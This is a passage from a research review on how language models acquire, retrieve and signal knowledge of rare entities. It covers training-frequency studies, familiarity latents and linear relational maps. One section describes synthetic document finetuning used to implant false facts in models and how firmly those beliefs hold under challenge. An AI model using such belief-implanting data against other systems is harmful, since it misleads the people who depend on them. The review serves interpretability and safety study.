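From these results, Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold, an interval between mentions beyond which a model forgets everything it gained from one mention before it sees the next. They argue that a model will never learn a fact whose mentions are further apart than this, however long it trains. If the mentions are closer together, knowledge of the fact will build up until the model can state it, which will happen early in training for a popular fact.

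The experiment's mentions were much closer together than a rare entity's would be. In the earlier example, two of an entity's 20 mentions named her employer. In a training run of 400,000 steps, the length of one run of OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model, those two would be about 200,000 steps apart. Chang and colleagues spaced their mentions 100 steps apart and followed the model for about 2,000 steps, so they estimated the threshold by extending the fitted line. They expect the real threshold to vary between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the corpus. Their account predicts that a model will retain very little of the employer fact, but they did not test intervals that long.

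### Learning from ordinary text

In a real corpus, mentions arrive irregularly and many facts must share the same weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. They regularly tested it on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages, and estimated each fact's frequency by counting how often its subject and answer co-occurred in Dolma.

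After 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, the link between frequency and recall was weak. By step 30,000, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.95, and at step 400,000 it was 0.93. Mallen and colleagues found a much lower correlation of 0.4 for GPT-3 on PopQA, probably because they measured success on individual questions instead of average recall at each level of frequency. English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and then barely rose. The facts were well known enough to be included in a dataset covering 12 languages, so accuracy on rarer facts may not level off as early.

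Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall from frequency alone by choosing the cutoff for each language that best separated recalled facts from the others. In English the best cutoff was 108 documents, which gave the right prediction for 82% of facts. That is weak evidence, since guessing that the model knew every fact would have been right about 80% of the time.

In the other 11 languages, the model recalled between 134 and 384 facts that fell below the cutoff. Liu and colleagues argue that it had learned most of these in English and carried them over. In support, they found that a question's hidden states were closer to those of its English version when the model recalled the rare fact than when it got the fact wrong. Many of the recalled facts concerned continents and religions, though, which are easy to guess. If they are right about transfer, a count in one language can understate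 how well a model knows someone. For example, a model might answer questions in Catalan about a Catalan official better because English newspapers had covered that person.

*LMEnt* makes it possible to trace each mention of an entity to the training step at which the model read it. It annotates all of English Wikipedia, 3.6 billion tokens, using three sources. Hyperlinks identify an entity reliably, but editors usually link only its first mention in an article. An entity-linking program finds later uses of the name, and another program matches expressions such as "the team" and "his hometown" to the entities they refer to. When large numbers of passages were retrieved for an entity, over 97% of those found through these annotations were about the right one, compared with 84% and 27% for two versions of string matching.

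Researchers trained 12 small models on the same text and tested the largest, with 1 billion parameters, on PopQA every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as learned in an interval if the model went from wrong to right, and as forgotten if it went from right to wrong. The rates of learning and forgetting both rose with the number of passages that mentioned the subject and answer together. The model forgot about 5% of facts with more than 1,000 such passages in the interval, and learned about 8% of facts with ten or fewer.

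The model may have forgotten common facts more often partly because it had learned more of them, although the pattern seems to contradict the account in which frequent mentions protect a fact. This explanation assumes that the percentages are shares of all the facts in a band, as the definitions suggest. Some of the 8% may also be lucky guesses, since a single correct answer was enough to count. Still, the result suggests that the learnability threshold is not a sharp boundary, at least for a small model trained on Wikipedia, where nearly every passage states facts about its subject.

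The form of a mention may matter too. Among facts with over 1,000 shared passages, the model answered correctly more often when a larger share of the passages named both entities explicitly, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". This comparison wasn't possible for the rarest facts, because all their passages used explicit names. LMEnt didn't change any mentions to test this, so the difference could come from the kinds of articles that use full names.

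### Why wording matters

A model can memorize a text without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, for whom it had been trained only on the biographies.

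When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy while reading the text but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More repetition didn't help. A larger model that had gone through the data 1,350 times still scored close to zero on everything except birth dates, which always came directly after the name. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6%. With different wording but a fixed order, it was 41%.

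In a model trained on one biography per person, a probe applied right after the name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time. It succeeded only when applied just before the employer appeared. The model had learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta". This lets it finish the biography but doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name. When a model was trained on varied biographies, a probe could identify all six facts as soon as the model had processed the name.

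This matters for little-known people, because the few documents about an engineer may all copy one conference biography. But Allen-Zhu and Li also found that other people's biographies can help. They added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and trained the models on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The celebrity biographies taught the model to attach facts to names for everyone, including people with one biography. Replacing them with text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the model seems to need examples in a similar form.

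Real corpora contain a great many varied biographies, so a current model has probably learned to attach facts to names in this way. Copied text would then interfere less with learning facts about an obscure person than the one-biography result suggests. The models in that experiment were also trained on each person's biography hundreds of times, whereas the engineer's may appear only twice in a real corpus.

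Chang and colleagues found weaker evidence that varied wording helps, because repetition and paraphrase eventually produced similar gains. But they tested whether the model could complete a sentence, often after a good deal of context from the passage, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li asked for facts with only the name as a clue. An auditor who asks a model about a person also gives only the name, so varied wording probably matters more for audits than the sentence-completion results suggest.

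### How a model retrieves a fact

To answer a question, a model has to use a name to find the right fact in its weights. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), do this. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

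The feed-forward parts of the early layers add information about an entity to the hidden state at the last token of its name, well before the model determines which fact is needed. Geva and colleagues measured this by converting the hidden state into a ranking of words and checking how many of the top 50, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity. By the upper layers, the share was close to 50%. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. Averaging the initial embeddings of a name's tokens gave shares of only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so most of the information came from the layers.

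Meanwhile, attention carries the relation (here, ownership) to the last token of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention then moves the matching attribute, Apple, from the name to that token. Geva and colleagues confirmed this by blocking attention between tokens. When they blocked the last token's attention to the name in the middle to upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final extraction worked as they describe in about 70% of cases.

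They analyzed only prompts that the models completed correctly, so the results do not show what happens with an entity about which the model has stored little. Presumably the early layers add little information specific to such an entity, leaving the later layers little to extract. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar sequence in Gemma 2, which suggests that the account also applies beyond the two older models.

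A model must develop this retrieval route before it can learn facts about individuals efficiently. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models with 44 million parameters on invented biographies similar to those of Allen-Zhu and Li, and always tested them on new wording. The models quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common. Their performance then stayed for a long time at exactly the best level possible without knowing anything about specific individuals. They began to learn who was born where only after this plateau, which lasted longer when the data included more people.

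The plateau comes from how training assigns corrections. When a model wrongly predicts "Shanghai" instead of "Cairo", training should adjust the weights that process the person's name. But the correction can reach the name only through attention, and early in training attention is spread over irrelevant words. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

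The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model developed the retrieval route sooner. The best results came when frequency was inversely proportional to rank raised to a power between 0.6 and 0.8. But the model then took longest to learn about the least frequent people, because they received fewer mentions. Mentions of famous people therefore help the model learn to retrieve facts about anyone, but they also take up most of the training text, which slows learning about obscure people. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training first on a small group and then on everyone equally, which developers can't easily do with web text.

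### Adding an entity after pretraining

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining, which means training it further on a much smaller set of text. In principle, this could teach the model about an entity it barely learned about in pretraining. But when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people in the biography experiments, its recall of people it already knew collapsed within a few hundred steps, while it learned almost nothing about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. With much longer training, the model did start to learn about the new people. Mixing in the original biographies restored some of the lost knowledge but did not prevent the initial collapse.

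One study found two reasons why fine-tuning struggles to add new facts to a language model. A model that has learned facts about the people in its training data also gives confident, wrong answers about people it has not seen, and fine-tuning first has to undo that confidence. The new facts also overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and a tiny network with no attention showed the same behavior, so fine-tuning probably damages the stored facts rather than the model's way of retrieving them.

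Larger models can absorb a lot of new information if developers train them for long enough. He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, continued training existing models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, covering 10.5 million entities. More than 4 million of the entities appeared in only one or two facts. To speed up learning, the researchers more often selected the facts that were hardest for a model. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 82% on a sample of the facts, with partial credit for overlapping words. Training on the facts also improved its answers to ordinary questions from PopQA.

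Even so, every model memorized facts about popular entities (the 5% that appeared most often in the 46 million facts) better than facts about rare ones (the 15% that appeared least often). Each fact occurred only once in the new data, so the gap can't come simply from some facts being repeated more there. The models may have already known the popular entities from pretraining. A popular entity can also be the answer to many questions, which makes it easier to guess.

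Adding one entity to a model is much easier than adding millions, because thousands of documents can cover a single subject, as in synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes many documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assume some statement is true, and another model then trains on them as if they were ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried stating the fact in a carefully written prompt and editing selected weights directly.

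Researchers tested whether a model would use a false fact it had been taught in tasks that didn't mention the fact. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. They also challenged the fact by telling the model that its training had included something false and by having another model argue against it for four turns. Models given the facts in a prompt used them in their work but often gave them up when challenged, and direct editing performed poorly throughout. Models trained on synthetic documents generally used the facts and kept them when challenged, sometimes citing supporting details from those documents.

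The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Probes could also distinguish such beliefs from genuine knowledge. Variety in the documents again helped, as Slocum and colleagues found that facts carried over to new situations better after training on diverse documents than after training on paraphrases of a single description.

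*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used synthetic documents to train a model to believe whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model. But the beliefs gave way when a user pushed back over several turns, while the beliefs of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact held up better. Training a fact into the weights therefore seems to make the belief firmer than putting the fact in the prompt.

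Most of the published examples concern subjects the models already knew well, such as Indonesia, the golfer Dustin Johnson and gravity. An invented fact about an obscure engineer might be easier to implant because the model knows nothing that contradicts it, or harder because the model would also have to learn to recognize the engineer's name. The nearest comparison in the work of Slocum and colleagues is a set of events after the model's training data ended, but these were so plausible that the untrained model often accepted them too, so they provide little evidence of how much training helped.

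Someone implanting a fact can give an entity far more mentions than it had in the pretraining corpus. An entity with 20 mentions would have 40,020 if each of the 40,000 synthetic documents named it. The new mentions would also come close together at the end of training, with no later text to weaken their effect. Such heavy training can make the model bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues found that this happened unless they mixed in web pages and marked the synthetic documents with a special tag.

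## How a model tells a familiar name from an unfamiliar one

Before a model can look up anything about Michael Jordan, it has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", two tokens that also occur in many other names. To locate this step in Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues ran the model on prompts about entities it knew and entities it didn't. They copied hidden states from a run on a known entity into a run on an unknown one and measured how far each copy moved the output toward the known entity's attribute. They did the same with the outputs of individual attention heads, which make up the attention part of each layer, and found that heads in the early layers combine the tokens.

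In some models this begins in the first layer. A forum post, *enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, describes neurons (single units in a feed-forward part) in that layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, that appear to distinguish two-token names the model knows from those it doesn't. The post uses a simplified description of these neurons to filter possible names quickly, without running every one through the model.

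Some names reach a language model as a single token, while others, even equally common ones, are split into pieces that the model has to combine. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) checked nearly half a million first names against 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text for language models. Among 7,469 of the more common names, at least one tokenizer had a single token for 49.8% of those associated with men and 25.7% of those associated with women. The share was 47.2% for names associated with non-Hispanic white people and 17.6% for names associated with non-Hispanic Black people. Name frequency and length explained part of these gaps, but after adjusting for both, men's names still had 3.36 times the odds of having their own token that women's names had.

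When a model combines the tokens of an unfamiliar name, it has little to look up. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, whom they had invented, plays. They traced the model's processing using features similar to a sparse autoencoder's latents. The separate tokens of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activated a group of features for unfamiliar names. "Michael Jordan" instead activated features specific to him.

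The hidden state at the end of "Batkin" therefore probably reflects mostly what the parts of the name suggest, such as that Michael is usually a man's name. The same would be true of a real engineer whose full name appears in a handful of documents. A model might guess only her gender and nationality from her name, which fits GPT-3's high accuracy on questions about countries at every level of popularity. If she shares a surname with a head of state, some of the model's associations with him may carry over to her. This is an inference, since the Anthropic researchers traced why Claude declined to answer, not what else it learned from the name.

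### Finding the latents

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether a model registers a name as familiar, using 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They prompted Gemma 2 for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a song's album, and used its answers, not the names' frequency, to decide which entities counted as known.

They then ran the model on the names and recorded which SAE latents were active at the last token. For each latent, they subtracted the share of unknown entities on which it was active from the share of known ones:

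$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}.$$

A latent active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. To avoid choosing a latent that works only for basketball players, the researchers scored each latent separately on players, films, cities and songs and kept the lowest of its four scores. The known-entity latent is the one whose lowest score is highest. They found the unknown-entity latent in the same way with the subtraction reversed, and excluded any latent active on more than 2% of randomly chosen tokens.

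The best latents were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, scores rose until about layer 9 and then leveled off. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latents were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity latents less often. They found the same main results in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B.

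The unknown names a study chooses affect what such a latent detects. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which uses these latents to make a model forget chosen entities, uses invented names such as "Jaime Vasquez" as its unknown names. A latent chosen this way separates famous names from invented ones, but it may not separate the name of a real but obscure person from an invented one.

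### Steering refusals and inventions

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the pretrained base version of Gemma 2 and tested them on the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and added a latent's direction to the hidden states at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. In the 2-billion-parameter model, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity, while adding the known-entity direction lowered them slightly. Editing the model's weights so that no part of it could add the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states sharply reduced refusals.

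In one example, the chat model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent an answer, while adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse a question about a famous player. These interventions were large, roughly twice the size of the hidden states, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random latents for comparison.

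The familiarity signal also affects whether the model looks up facts. Attention heads that extract attributes attend more to the last token of a known name than to that of an unknown one. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. If a model has stored a few facts about an obscure person but her name activates the unknown-entity latent, the later layers may fail to retrieve them. This might partly explain the finding in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models encode rare facts they can't recall directly, though Ferrando and colleagues did not test this.

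*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) supports the link between familiarity and refusal in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka asked the model about 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and defined the familiarity direction as the average hidden state for the famous names minus the average for all the others. Subtracting enough of this direction raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random directions of equal size garbled the output without producing refusals.

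Brzezinka derived the direction from the same 126 names used to test it and added it at every position while the model was writing its answer, both of which could exaggerate the effect. The results show that this direction can control refusals, but not that it normally determines whether the model refuses.

Steering was less successful in smaller models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found three distinct directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, in Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B. Steering along any one of them made most wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of the answers that began this way became actual refusals, and the rest went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing any hidden state, produced actual refusals at the same rate. Steering the other way turned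 most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. In this model, the directions seem to control how an answer opens and to have little effect on the knowledge behind it.

### What a model does by default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining to answer appears to be the default. Anthropic's researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that any prompt in chat format activates. A name the model knows activates other features that suppress this group, which lets the model answer. An invented name activates none of the suppressing features, so the model declines to answer. Turning up these suppressing features led Claude to invent an answer about Michael Batkin. When the researchers turned them down for Michael Jordan, Claude sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

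Other interventions did not work as the researchers expected. Turning up the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport. The changes also had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. The researchers concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

Smaller models from other developers often answer by default. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four models from Bielik, a family designed for Polish, on famous, obscure and invented athletes. In 2,520 answers, the models refused twice and hedged once. Yet a probe reading their hidden states before they began to answer distinguished famous from invented names almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen famous name above a randomly chosen invented one, was 0.99 to 1.00, where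 0.5 is chance.

Qwen3-1.7B does refuse, but for a different reason. Kazei asked it 784 questions, and all 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It never refused any of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Nearly every question about a later event mentioned a year, which would be enough to trigger a refusal without the model judging whether it recognized the people involved.

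Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that used only the question, including its wording, length and topic. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers. The advantage was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B, too small to distinguish from chance variation. Without this comparison, a probe could seem to detect a model's uncertainty when it only detects that a question mentions 2025.

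Even a model that refuses questions about unfamiliar names may do so because of the type of question. In Brzezinka's tests, Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about cities. The difference suggests that Google trained it to be cautious about biographies. Other models answer by default, so an auditor can't infer from an answer that the model recognized the name.

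### Whether the signal follows frequency

Since Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities into only two groups, their results don't show whether familiarity increases gradually with the number of mentions. Brzezinka tested this with 1,200 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, divided into ten bands by how many people viewed their Polish Wikipedia pages over a year, and 240 invented names. Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular bands from the invented names, then checked whether its scores also followed popularity among the real names.

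In models adapted to Polish, a name's probe score tended to rise with its page views. The correlation, averaged over the four types of entity, was between 0.28 and 0.57 in Bielik and in PLLuM, a family that includes other developers' models with further training on Polish text. It was at most 0.11 in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, which were not focused on Polish. Probes on these models could distinguish real from invented names, but gave famous and obscure ones about the same score.

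Comparisons of PLLuM models with the models they were built from suggest that exposure to Polish text strengthens the correlation. It rose from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 in the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in its PLLuM successor. The two models in each pair share an architecture and tokenizer. By contrast, the correlation was only slightly higher in Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters (0.11) than in the version with 1.7 billion (0.08).

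Part of what the probe detects may be whether a name looks real. A classifier that saw only sequences of letters separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.79, while the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the largest model of each family. Even the least viewed entities had a Polish Wikipedia article, so the study doesn't show whether a model would score a person without one, such as an engineer with a few papers, any higher than an invented name.

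### Recognizing a name without knowing the person

The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 responds to LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*, so it marks a name as known without identifying its bearer. Recognition can also lead a model to answer when it lacks the fact it needs. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the features that mark a known entity were weakly active on his name. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the model declined to answer, as it had without intervention when asked about the less famous Josh Batson. Recognizing Karpathy's name seems to have prevented an appropriate refusal.

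A language model can recognize a name while knowing little about the person. In the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe could already distinguish famous from invented athletes almost perfectly. Yet that model did not answer correctly all five times for any of the 42 famous athletes, while the 11-billion-parameter model did so for 19. Under a more lenient standard, which accepted answers with the main facts right, the counts were 6 and 33. Brzezinka notes that the strict standard sometimes penalized answers for being cut off, so the true figures probably lie between the strict and lenient counts. The models often identified the athlete correctly and then made up achievements.

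Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict whether an answer will be wrong, using only questions the model had tried to answer. The best one, in an older Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. It separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is better than chance but far below the scores for telling famous names from invented ones. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post about the model's behavior in Arabic, gives an extreme example in which the model confidently associated the Eiffel Tower with Dubai and steering still worked on this false association.

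### How distinct rare names are

If the familiarity signal doesn't identify a person, the model has to distinguish her from others by the rest of the hidden state for her name. Most of the evidence on how well models do this for rare names comes from BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Researchers usually measure cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

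In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) compared 134 countries whose names are single tokens in BERT. They used a copy of Wikipedia and a collection of books to estimate how often each name appeared in the model's training data. The average similarity between countries was 0.610 among the tenth with the least frequent names and 0.582 among the tenth with the most frequent names. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59.

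Frequency had a statistically significant but small effect, explaining only 8% of the variation in how similar a country's name was to the others. It explained 9% when every name appeared in the same sentences, so the result doesn't depend on what the test sentences were about. But the training text may describe many rarely mentioned countries in similar ways, which would make their names similar for reasons other than rarity.

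Names with several tokens are harder to compare, because researchers have to reduce each name to one list of numbers. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the tokens, multi-token country names were more similar to one another than single-token names were (0.668 against 0.628), but when they used only the first token, multi-token names were less similar (0.589 against 0.625). Whether rare names look crowded together therefore depends partly on how researchers combine the tokens. Studies of newer models usually read the last token, which Zhou and colleagues did not try.

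*Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) found the opposite of crowding in GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on questions about everyday social situations. In the model's last layer, the least common first names were less similar to one another than the most common ones were. Names of people may behave differently from names of countries, and the fine-tuning may also have changed the pattern.

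A related measure is how much the hidden state for one name varies between sentences. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied American first names and found that the representations of rare names varied less between contexts. They argue that the models had overfitted these names to the few contexts in which those names appeared in training. They also reported a link between a name's frequency and how much its representation changed from layer to layer, but Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew that result after finding a bug in the code. The erratum doesn't affect the finding about contexts.

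*Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) found the same for words in general, with representations of rare words covering a smaller range. Representations of North American and European country names also varied more between contexts, and were more distinct from each other, than those of South American and African country names.

A model might represent a rare name in nearly the same way in every context and still distinguish it from other names. None of these studies tested little-known people's names in a current model for both variation across contexts and similarity to other names.

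Zhou and colleagues showed that more training text can make a rare name easier for a model to produce. They hid country names in Wikipedia sentences and asked BERT to fill them in. It was right 42% of the time for frequently mentioned countries and 26% for rarely mentioned ones. They then trained it further on 1,000 sentences about each of 20 randomly chosen countries. Performance rose by 13% on those countries and fell by 3% on the others. The chosen countries' share of BERT's guesses also more than doubled from its original 17%, so some of the improvement may have come from guessing those names more often.

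## Linear maps from an entity to its attributes and the frequency at which they appear

To name a person's employer, a language model usually needs many layers of computation to get from the hidden state for the person's name to the company's name. For some relations, a linear relational embedding gives almost the same result with a single linear map. These maps tend to work well for relations whose entities and attributes often appear together in the training text, so researchers can use them to compare corpus counts with a model's internal structure.

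### Approximating a model with a linear map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, developed the usual way of finding these maps. They treat everything the model computes between a name and the answer as one function, *F*. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", *F* takes the hidden state at the last token of the name, in a middle layer, to the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". *F* is not linear, but over a short distance a smooth function is close to a straight line. If **s**₀ is the hidden state for one example, then for a nearby hidden state **s**,

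$$F(\mathbf{s}) \approx F(\mathbf{s}_0) + W(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_0) = W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = F(\mathbf{s}_0) - W\mathbf{s}_0.$$

Here *W* is the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly.

Suppose each hidden state were a single number. If Davis's hidden state is 2, and *F* has the value 5 and the slope 3 there, the approximation is 5 + 3(*s* − 2), or 3*s* − 1, so *W* is 3 and *b* is −1. For another musician whose hidden state is 2.5, the map predicts 6.5 without running the model's later layers.

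An approximation around Miles Davis may not work for anyone else, so Hernandez and colleagues compute the Jacobian and the offset for eight musicians and average them:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} W_i, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(F(\mathbf{s}_i) - W_i\mathbf{s}_i\right).$$

Each musician's prompt begins with the other seven musicians and their instruments, which shows what kind of answer should follow. The averaged slope, *W*, was too shallow. In four relations checked in GPT-J, the output changed between 2.5 and 4.3 times as much from one subject to another as *W* predicted. *W* is therefore multiplied by a constant, β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

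The method calculates this map from the model's own computation, whereas a probe is trained on labeled examples. This reduces the risk that the map itself has learned the answers.

### Testing a map

Hernandez and colleagues score each map in two ways. One is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token. It measures agreement with the model rather than accuracy, so if the model wrongly predicts that a tuba player plays the trumpet, a faithful map will too.

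Causality measures whether the map can be used to change the model's answer. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers take the output **o**′ for the guitarist Cat Stevens and run the map backward to find the change in Davis's hidden state that should produce it:

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^{-1}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o}).$$

In the single-number example, if the output is 5 for Davis and 8 for Stevens, dividing the difference of 3 by the slope of 3 gives a change of 1. The researchers add this change to Davis's hidden state and let the model continue. Before the edit, GPT-J continued the sentence with "trumpet in his band", and after it, with "guitar live with his band". The causality score is the share of such edits that make the new answer the model's top prediction. The researchers invert only the strongest components of *W*, because inverting the weak ones amplifies noise.

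As with steering along a probe's direction, changing the model's answer is better evidence than matching it that the model uses the information.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, counting only facts the model already got right. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for 48% of the relations. For countries and their capitals, faithfulness was 84% to 87%, depending on the prompt's wording, and causality was 92% to 94%. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method they tried was faithful more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the names of people and companies form too large a set of possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

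A map can also reveal a fact that the model is about to contradict. The researchers twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the same sentence. GPT-J ranked the correct answer first on only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The relation's map, applied to the hidden state for the subject, ranked it first on 54%.

### Counting pairs in the training text

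In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether frequency explains why some relations have good maps and others don't. They used 25 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, with 10,488 different subjects and objects (answers such as "trumpet"). They left out the relation between landmarks and continents because Antarctica was the answer 74% of the time.

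They counted these names in the roughly 2 trillion tokens of Dolma on which Ai2 trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Their program searched the sequences of tokens the models received, which took about a day on 900 processors. It counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence. This is stricter than counting co-occurrences in whole documents, since training often splits a document into several sequences. The program matches strings, so it also can't distinguish between entities that share a name.

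Because the order of OLMo's training text is public, Merullo and colleagues could work out how often each pair had appeared by any point in training. They compared these counts with the quality of the maps at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens into training. They also tested the fully trained GPT-J, using document counts from its training corpus, the Pile.

They calculated a new map for each relation at each checkpoint, always from the same eight examples. At early checkpoints, the model got many of these examples wrong, but maps calculated from wrong answers worked about as well as those calculated from right ones. They relied mainly on causality to evaluate the maps, because an early checkpoint that gives the same answer to nearly every question can score high on faithfulness without representing the relation.

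In the OLMo models, a relation's causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects appeared together, on average. The correlation was 0.66 with subject counts alone and 0.59 with object counts alone. As in the trivia results of Kandpal and colleagues, how often two names appeared together was a better predictor than how often either one appeared.

Merullo and colleagues treated causality above 0.9 as nearly perfect linearity. Average causality exceeded this level once a relation's pairs co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo model. The stage of training made little difference. If a relation had passed the co-occurrence threshold by 41 billion tokens, 2% of the way through training, it very likely already had a good linear map.

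The thresholds suggest that larger models need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this, and GPT-J was trained on different text. The study also can't show that co-occurrences cause good maps to form, since that would require retraining a model with altered counts. Frequent pairs probably also appear in more varied wording. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the way a text presents a fact has minimal effect on the maps, but they did not test this. This is a serious gap because Allen-Zhu and Li found that wording had a very large effect on whether a model could retrieve a fact from a name.

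The correlation between counts and causality was also weaker, at 0.42, for eight relations involving common sense, such as the color of a fruit. One of these relations connects the task "researching history" with "historian". A model could learn that connection from many texts that don't contain both phrases, so the counts miss much of the relevant training text.

### Rare members of a relation

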